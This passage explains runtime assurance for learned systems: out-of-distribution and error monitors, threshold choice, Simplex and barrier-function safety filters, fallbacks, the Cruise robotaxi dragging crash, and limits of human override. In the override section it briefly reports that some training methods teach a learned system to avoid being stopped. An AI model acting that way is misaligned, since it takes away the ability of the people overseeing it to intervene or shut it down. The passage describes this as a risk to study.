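**Reconstruction error** is an anomaly score computed with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The designer trains the autoencoder on the same data as the monitored model. The score is the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, and it tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues note that the method is less accurate near the edge of the distribution, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance computed in the middle layer helps. Because the autoencoder works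 separately from the monitored model, its score contains no information about that model's mistakes on familiar inputs.

**Ensemble disagreement.** The designer trains several models, with different random starting points or designs, and runs them all. If five models put the probability of a stop sign at 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, the standard deviation is 0.01. If they give 0.99, 0.10, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.76, the standard deviation is 0.34, and the monitor raises an alarm. Five models need about five times the computation of one, and models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, though useful for testing a system before release.

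All of these measures are indirect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based methods detect atypical features and logit-based methods detect low confidence, and that neither is the same as detecting an input from another distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and these may be much the same for a fox as for a dog. Only a few feature dimensions help to identify any given kind of unfamiliar input, and designers usually can't tell which ones without examples of that kind. Better tuning of the detector doesn't remove the resulting errors.

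### Choosing a threshold without examples of the unknown

To turn anomaly scores into alarms, a designer has to set a threshold, usually using only familiar data. For example, the designer might run the monitor on 1,000 inputs that the model answers correctly and set the threshold so that the monitor accepts the 950 with the lowest anomaly scores. The false-alarm rate will then be about 5% for as long as conditions stay the same. But this method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, because no failures were used to set the threshold.

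Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A high AUROC means a good threshold exists, but a designer who lacks examples of the bad cases may not find it.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They combined three image datasets, two network designs and four scoring methods to make 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three kinds of image degradation (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to make the model fail. For each monitor and threat, they set the threshold using four different collections of data: familiar images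 alone, familiar images plus the threat being tested, familiar images plus the other eight threats, and familiar images plus all nine threats.

Thresholds worked best when the designer had examples of the coming threat and used them without examples of other threats. Adding the eight other threats improved the results under one way of optimizing the threshold but worsened them under another. Once those eight were included, adding the coming threat made no significant difference, apparently because its examples were too few among the rest.

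For designers who don't know what threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar data alone and choosing the threshold that maximizes

√(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure. Thresholds chosen with the more common F1 score, which balances errors caught against false alarms, rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials until the researchers evened out the numbers of right and wrong answers in the tuning data. The usual 95% rule raised fewer false alarms than the recommended method but also caught fewer errors, and its overall balance was worse.

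These results cast doubt on some published figures. Several studies tune their monitors on part of the same data they use for testing, which amounts to knowing the threat in advance. Dang and colleagues observe that a designer who had examples of the threat would normally add them to the model's training data.

### Would a perfect OOD detector be enough?

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. They combined three image datasets, each with nine OOD sets, and two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios. They could simulate a perfect detector because they had built the test sets themselves and knew which images were OOD.

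When the OOD images came from unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It did worse on degraded images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Even 93% overstates how well the detector would do in deployment if unfamiliar images are rarer there than in the test sets. Suppose a classifier misreads 7% of familiar images and is tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes. It gets every new-class image wrong, since the right answer isn't among its options. A perfect OOD detector catches those 10,000 errors but misses the 700 on familiar images, so it catches 93% of the total. In a deployment with only 100 new-class images for every 10,000 familiar ones, it would catch 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%.

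The team also ranked six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images and by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. For instance, the box method was clearly the most cautious at catching errors but did not stand out on the OOD test. Someone who chose a monitor from published OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping OOD images in the tests and scoring monitors on the model's errors, which takes no extra data.

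Designers usually fit a monitor to the whole training set, including examples that the model gets wrong. Leaving those examples out shrank the boxes and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor together on a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They used LARD, a public dataset of runway images whose training set holds 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. They kept the 64% that fell within the range of positions and angles they took as the ODD. They then trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 pictures of five others. The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of another 79 runways.

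The monitors worked in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits for a normal landing approach. It could not check the weather, because the dataset has no record of it.
2. The OOD monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected any picture with an extreme value by the standards of the training set.
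3. The OMS monitor used the box method on values from the layer before the detector's output, with boxes fitted only to correct detections.

A detection counted as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least 70%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. A picture with any error in it counted as an error. The researchers measured safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct results rejected), each as a share of all pictures. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the errors that would be caught by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

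| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues point out that the gains nearly add up, and take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. But together they also rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught almost as many errors. The error rate among the accepted pictures was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. Only the OMS monitor did much better than chance on these ordinary pictures, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection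 would have.

The researchers then degraded the test pictures with brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. The OOD monitor was much better at catching errors on these pictures, mostly because it rejected nearly all of them. In the strongest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of pictures. The monitor caught almost all of those errors, but it also rejected pictures the detector had handled correctly, which made up 66.6% of the total. With the strongest noise it rejected every picture, which is reasonable when the detector is wrong on 82% of them. The monitor was less sensitive to frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of pictures, and the monitor caught errors on only 6%.

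The OMS monitor performed poorly on the degraded images. Under the strongest noise, it caught errors on 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. The monitor relies on the detector's internal values, and the noise that disrupted the detector also disrupted those values. The OOD monitor did not have this weakness because it measured the image directly.

Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so more sophisticated ones may well do better.

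*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a second runway study, reports a much higher score on an easier test. The researchers broke down the internal values of an image model into 512 recurring patterns. Some responded to runway markings and edges, others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite source. A simple classifier that checked for about 34 of these patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers call an input out-of-model-scope if the internal patterns that the model needs are missing, which is different from the model being wrong. Their negative examples were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the result shows that the monitor can detect whether there is a runway to find. The test did not measure whether it can also detect when the model has put the corners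 of a visible runway in the wrong place.

### What a detector can learn in principle

Better engineering will improve these results, but a detector can learn only so much from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as its training set grows, whatever unfamiliar data it later receives. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can do this in general, because the same input might be familiar in one situation and unfamiliar in another while the training data look the same in both.

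Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries, and an unfamiliar input may lie in any gap between the examples.

Anomaly detection is easier if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept every input less than τ from a training example and reject everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works in the long run, although nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take unless the familiar region has a known maximum size.

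Even then, the number may be enormous. Dividing a line of length 1 into pieces of length 0.1 gives 10 pieces, but dividing a 100-dimensional cube the same way gives 10¹⁰⁰, and images have far more than 100 dimensions. Practical detectors avoid this by measuring distance between a network's features, but the guarantee then depends on whether those features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

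Fang and colleagues also have positive results, including for images that clearly differ from the training set in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to be well separated. That would fit Hodge and colleagues' remark that it is still an open problem to detect unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

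### From an anomaly to a hazard

Hodge and colleagues warn engineers against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They found that some researchers treat "in distribution" as "safe" and "out of distribution" (OOD) as "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar situation well, and a change in the data can even be an improvement, as when a medical system's training set gains more patients from a minority group. But the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, assumes the intended conditions, so it cannot be relied on for OOD inputs.

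Most research, they add, examines how unusual data affects the model but not how the model's errors then affect the vehicle or robot. The same misread sign might make a car brake for no reason or drive through a junction. A detector with 99% accuracy can be adequate in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what happens in the remaining 1% of cases.

They also describe a trade-off between sensitivity and robustness. A detector tuned to notice fine differences, such as a new kind of road sign, is more easily disturbed by harmless noise, but making it robust to noise can make it miss differences that matter. They recommend using several monitors and writing the requirement in numbers, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, because no one can test a requirement for "a robust detector".

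Some changes, such as dirt slowly building up on a camera lens, may not make any single input look abnormal. Engineers detect them by comparing batches of recent inputs with the training data, using statistical tests for a difference between distributions. Hodge and colleagues advise monitoring over several time spans, because a failed light in a warehouse needs an alarm within moments, while the growth of plants around a farm robot only shows over weeks.

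### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs would make a system fail, and a monitor catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| | Would cause failure | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
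| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if r is the share of inputs that would cause failure, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The monitor still cuts the failures from 100 to 5 if the fallback works every time. An input that sets off the alarm is almost 19 times as likely to cause a failure as an average one. But the system activates its fallback about 54 times for each failure it prevents. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the monitor is worthwhile only if a failure does more than about 54 times as much harm as one use of the fallback.

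Slowing down slightly for a few seconds could easily meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not, because the car behind may run into the stopping car. If more than about 1.9% of those stops caused an accident as bad as the one the monitor was meant to prevent, the monitor would do more harm than good. At one input a second, this monitor raises an alarm about every 20 seconds, so passengers and other drivers would have to put up with the fallback that often.

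In the runway test, about 24% of rejections with all three monitors were real errors. This result favors the monitors because the detector failed on a fifth of the pictures. A better detector would make fewer errors, so a smaller share of rejections would be real errors at the same false-alarm rate.

To make half the alarms real without catching fewer failures, the designer in the example would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Requiring two monitors to agree would help. If both had the rates above and made their mistakes independently, about 27% of their joint alarms would be real, but they would miss 10 failures instead of 5. Acting on an alarm from either monitor would miss almost no failures, but only 1% of the alarms would be real. Monitors that read the same picture tend to make some of the same mistakes, so requiring agreement removes fewer false alarms than this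 calculation suggests. A designer can also wait for an alarm to persist over several frames, which filters out brief disturbances but leaves less time to act on a real alarm.

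## What should take control when a model cannot be trusted?

When a monitor rejects a model's output, the fallback may be a simpler program, a slower mode of operation or just the brakes. A badly chosen fallback can make matters worse. In 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road because its fallback was to pull over and it had wrongly estimated where she was.

### The Simplex architecture

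In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the paper's idea as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, has two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. The high-performance controller does the job well and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify, and keeps the system safe even if it does the job slowly or badly. The decision module checks the state of the system and the action the high-performance controller proposes. If the action could lead to danger, the module hands control to the high-assurance controller.

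The difficulty lies in timing the handover. A car five metres from a wall at 15 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The decision module has to act while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller can keep it safe. For a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the recoverable region is

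d ≥ v² / (2a)

At 15 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 metres.

A module that checks the car ten times a second must switch before the distance falls to 22.5 metres. If the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check, the car could cover 1.5 metres in that tenth of a second and reach 15.3 m/s, from which braking takes 23.4 metres. The module should therefore switch at any distance below 24.9 metres.

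The module also has to decide when to hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the module in the example returned control at 25 metres, the learned controller could immediately push the car back to the boundary, and the two controllers might alternate several times a second. A designer can prevent this by requiring a wider margin before the return, such as 35 metres, or a few uneventful seconds.

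Simplex changes which parts of a system engineers have to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that concentrates verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, as a way to certify systems whose main controller cannot meet current standards. Developers can then upgrade the main controller without verifying it, but the verified parts need protection from it. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the backup controller and the decision logic on a separate chip to keep a plant safe even if malware has infected the main controller.

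### Finding the boundary

Runtime assurance covers methods that check a controller's commands during operation and intervene when they threaten a safety limit. The methods differ mainly in how they find the recoverable region, the set of states from which the machine can still be kept within its safety limits. For most machines, this region is much more complicated than a stopping distance.

Designers can work out before deployment when a backup controller can safely take over. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues look for a function of the system's state that has one sign in every unsafe state and the opposite sign in every state the backup controller can lead to. Such a function, called a barrier certificate, proves that the backup controller never takes the system from those states into an unsafe one. This leaves little to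 compute while the machine is running. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the guarantee is only as accurate as the certificate, and that a restrictive certificate makes the system over-cautious.

Reachability analysis can find the boundary during operation instead. The computer calculates every position the vehicle could reach over the next few seconds, given limits on its steering and acceleration. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safety controller takes over if this set of positions overlaps an obstacle or the corresponding set for another vehicle. Allowing for what others might do can greatly enlarge the margin. If the obstacle in the earlier example is a cyclist who might ride towards the car at 5 m/s, she could cover 15 metres in the three seconds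 the car needs to stop. The required distance then rises from 22.5 to 37.5 metres, and the car will often brake for cyclists who were about to turn off.

Control barrier functions correct the learned controller gradually instead of replacing it. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and a filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

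where γ is a constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 30 m | Acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | No acceleration |
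| 30 m | 7.5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 22.5 m | 0 m | Braking at 5 m/s² |

The filter leaves the learned controller in charge as long as its commands stay within the limits. However, such filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between corrections.

Shielding suits systems with a limited set of states and actions, and researchers use it mainly in reinforcement learning. A program works through a model of the system in advance and finds every action after which no later actions can guarantee safety. During operation, the shield blocks those actions. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and an open valve adds 5 litres a second, but the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve adds at least 15 litres, so the shield should block that action whenever the tank holds more than 85 litres. A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at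 90 litres, because the level would then be 95, but the tank would overflow within the next two seconds.

All of these methods normally need a backup that someone has verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking plans instead of controllers. Before the system carries out a command from the advanced controller, the decision module tests it together with a sequence of backup commands meant to bring the system to safety. If the test fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. The backup controller can therefore be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft, and the architecture provably prevents collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

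### What the guarantees take for granted

The proofs behind these methods apply only to the world as the perception system describes it. If the measured distance to an obstacle may be wrong by up to two metres, the designer can add two metres to the margin. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian altogether, d becomes the distance to whatever is behind her. The decision module's distance check passes, the barrier function stays positive, the reachable set overlaps no detected obstacle, and the car keeps driving.

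A shield has the same weakness if it receives the wrong state, such as when a faulty gauge reads 60 litres but the tank contains 90. Mehmood's check also depends on knowing where the other aircraft are. The monitors for unusual inputs in the previous section can help, but they also miss some failures. A separate sensor gives better protection if it measures something simpler, such as a radar that detects an object ahead without having to identify it.

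The proofs also assume that the machine behaves as its model predicts. On an icy road where the brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s², the car in the example needs 56 metres to stop instead of 22.5. A decision module that still assumed 22.5 metres would hand control to the verified controller far too late, and the car would hit the obstacle even though the controller braked correctly.

### How early the warning has to come

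Braking distance is only part of the distance a car needs. It also keeps moving while a monitor detects the failure and the system switches to the fallback. At 15 m/s, a delay of half a second adds 7.5 metres to the 22.5 metres of braking, so the monitor has to warn at least 30 metres ahead. A delay of 1.5 seconds adds 22.5 metres, which makes 45. With a delay of t seconds, the total is

v × t + v² / (2a)

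| Speed | Braking alone | With 0.5 s delay | With 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 30 m | 45 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 135 m |

A warning that comes slightly too late can lose most of its value. Suppose the monitor warns 30 metres before an obstacle, but the brakes engage 1.5 seconds later. At 15 m/s, the car has only 7.5 metres left to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

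The delay includes any time the monitor spends confirming an alarm, such as the half second needed to collect five frames from a camera that takes ten a second. A graded response lets the system wait for stronger evidence before it makes an emergency stop. If the car slows from 15 to 10 m/s at the first sign of trouble, it then needs 25 metres to stop instead of 45 with the longer delay, and a false alarm adds only a few seconds to the trip.

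### When stopping is not enough

Many systems have several fallbacks, each for a different degree of failure. A filing by Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned, lists five degraded states for its cars:

| State | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
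| 3 | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually under the backup system and steer out of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The fallback is generally simpler when the car can do less. Stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes. Pulling over also requires steering, a map and an accurate view of everything around the car, but it leaves the car less exposed to traffic from behind.

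Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns against taking the name literally. The industry document that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A stopped car with someone trapped underneath could still meet the definition.

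An aircraft in flight cannot pull over and stop, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. One way to achieve this is redundancy. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in all the hardware that the electronic flight controls depend on: computers, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. If one of three computers disagrees with the other two, they can outvote it and keep flying the aircraft. Two computers would not be enough, because a disagreement between them would not show which one was wrong.

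Common-cause failures can cancel much of this benefit. Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. But if 1% of each computer's failures have a cause that disables all three together, the chance of losing all three that way is 10 in a million. Adding a fourth identical computer would not reduce that chance.

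Aircraft can also fall back to simpler control. *Flight Control Laws* lists the control modes of Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380: normal law, alternate law, direct law and a mechanical backup. In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Alternate law drops some of these protections, and in direct law the pilot's stick moves the control surfaces without these protections. Each step down needs fewer working sensors and computers but more work from the pilot.

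In a talk, Lala (2019) presented aircraft flight controls as a case study for designers of autonomous vehicles. The analogy is good for power supplies, brakes and steering. It is weaker for perception, where three networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes. A driverless car that has reached its last fallback mode also has no pilot to take over.

### Fallbacks that a foundation model chooses

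A fixed list of fallbacks may not include the right one. A drone with a damaged propeller should land soon, but whether it should land on a flat surface depends on whether that surface is a roof, a road or a frozen pond. Some researchers have therefore used foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to choose a fallback.

In AESOP, which Rohan Sinha and colleagues presented in 2024, a fast detector uses a language model's internal representations to compare what a robot observes with familiar situations. If it flags an anomaly, a slower language model decides whether the robot needs a fallback and which one. The robot keeps moving in the meantime (at 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 22.5 metres in 1.5 seconds), so the motion planner keeps every candidate fallback reachable until the slower model answers. In the researchers' tests, the fast detector identified anomalies better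 than much larger GPT models that wrote out their reasoning.

FORTRESS, which Milan Ganai and colleagues presented in 2025, does more of the slow work in advance. During normal operation, a model that reads both images and text periodically identifies places the robot could retreat to and predicts what could go wrong. When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner quickly finds a path to one of those places, avoiding areas that match the predicted dangers. FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than a slow model consulted on the spot, and it improved safety in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

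The fallback is now a learned system too. A foundation model can misread a scene for the same reasons as the model it replaces, especially if both use the same camera. A check like Mehmood's solves part of this problem, because a simple program can verify that the path to a landing site keeps clear of known obstacles, whichever model proposed it. But the program cannot verify that the site is an empty field and not a tarpaulin over a market stall, and judgements of that kind are the reason for using a foundation model. AESOP and FORTRESS therefore let a robot handle more situations, but they do not give the guarantee of a verified backup.

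### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, neither of them fully independent. Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise published Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two accounts and disagreed with parts of both.

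The Cruise car, which had nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

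| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
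| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman argues that the car could have stopped if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane. By Exponent's figures, that was the last moment when braking could have worked, which left no time to detect her. The software took 0.53 seconds to detect her, and in that time the car covered about 4.4 of the 6.55 metres it had.

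Koopman's case is stronger for the seconds before she landed. The car had sped up by about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s) and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her, by a rough calculation from Exponent's timings. By the formula above, with braking at 5 m/s², it needed about 18 metres to stop, even with a delay of 1.5 seconds. But its software checked only whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would enter the car's path, not whether they might collide with each other.

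After the impact, the car could either make an emergency stop and stay where it was or pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. The software selected between these partly according to where the object had struck the car, which it estimated from the object's last tracked position. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, the laser sensors that supplied the tracking data. Only her raised leg was visible, pointing towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and selected the option of pulling over.

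The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to reject that position. The car therefore set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Throughout the manoeuvre, a camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The computers were running and the sensors were delivering data, so the car was not in any of Cruise's five degraded states when it hit the pedestrian. The collision software had the wrong position for her, and every later decision followed from that error. The crash did not result from failing to recognise her as human, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

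A much cruder signal ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. When the wheel-speed sensors registered the difference, the car entered a degraded state and stopped. Nothing in the car had detected a person underneath. Without the mismatch, Koopman reports, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The signal worked because it came from the wheels and not from the cameras, the lidar or the map. Even so, the car took three seconds to stop from a low speed, which fits Koopman's reading that the degraded state called for a gradual stop, not the immediate one that Exponent describes.

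A fallback that depends on perceiving the surroundings accurately is a poor choice just after an event that has disrupted that perception. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the reasoning behind Chow's rule justifies moving only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.01%. The software had tracked a pedestrian nearby, lost her, and then registered a collision, so it had no basis for putting the chance that low.

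Koopman proposes that after a crash, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, also from 2024, he adds that waiting for confirmation from remote staff could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already moving. However, stationary robotaxis can block streets, as they had in San Francisco before the crash and did again in a later blackout. Koopman suggests that criticism of the earlier incidents may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

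The company also responded badly. Staff first classified the crash as a minor collision. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but staff did not mention it in meetings with state and federal regulators that day. They played a video instead, or tried to over poor internet connections. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement. Smith considers it clear that Cruise misled the public and, at some point, did so intentionally. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

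The rest of the fleet had the same defect, but Cruise did not pause all its driverless cars until 26 October. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 of them and estimates that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 40,000 miles a year, there would be one such collision about every three months at the higher rate, or every two and a half years at the lower. Cruise changed the collision software and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

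## Can a person take over in time?

Whether a person can take over in time depends largely on what they were doing beforehand. Someone who has been controlling a process, or who has several minutes to study it, can often correct a failure. People do much worse when they have to intervene within seconds after a system has run smoothly for months. Some training methods also teach the learned system to avoid being stopped, which can make it harder for a person to take over.

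### Four forms of override

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Leveson's work to list four conditions for controlling a system: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A person overseeing an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The table applies these conditions to a computer that runs a chemical reactor.

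| Form of override | What the person must notice | What they must understand | How long they have | What they must be free to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | A flaw in the proposed action | What the action would do to the reactor | As long as the action can wait | Refuse, even if this delays production |
| Supervising and intervening | A reading that is drifting | Whether the computer is already correcting it | Until the drift becomes dangerous | Change the computer's settings |
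| Taking manual control | That the computer can't cope | The reactor's present state and how to work the valves | Until the reactor becomes unstable | Run the plant without the computer |
| Stopping the system | A sign of danger | Whether stopping is safe | Until damage occurs, minus the time a shutdown takes | Halt production without asking first |

Approval is the only form in which the system waits for the person. Stopping the system requires the least understanding, provided that a safe state exists, while manual control requires the most, because the person has to take over a task just when the computer has failed at it. In all four forms, a person who expects a reprimand for every false alarm is likely to hesitate, even if the manual gives them the authority to act.

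### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why manual control often works less well than expected. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Her examples come mostly from chemical plants and power stations, with some from aircraft.

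Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-judged adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. After watching a computer do the work for long enough, the experienced operator performs like a novice. But when a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and worried that later generations would never acquire those skills.

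An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer at once doesn't have that time, and so acts on very little information.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A person also can't check in real time whether a computer is making the right decisions if it was installed because it decides faster and better.

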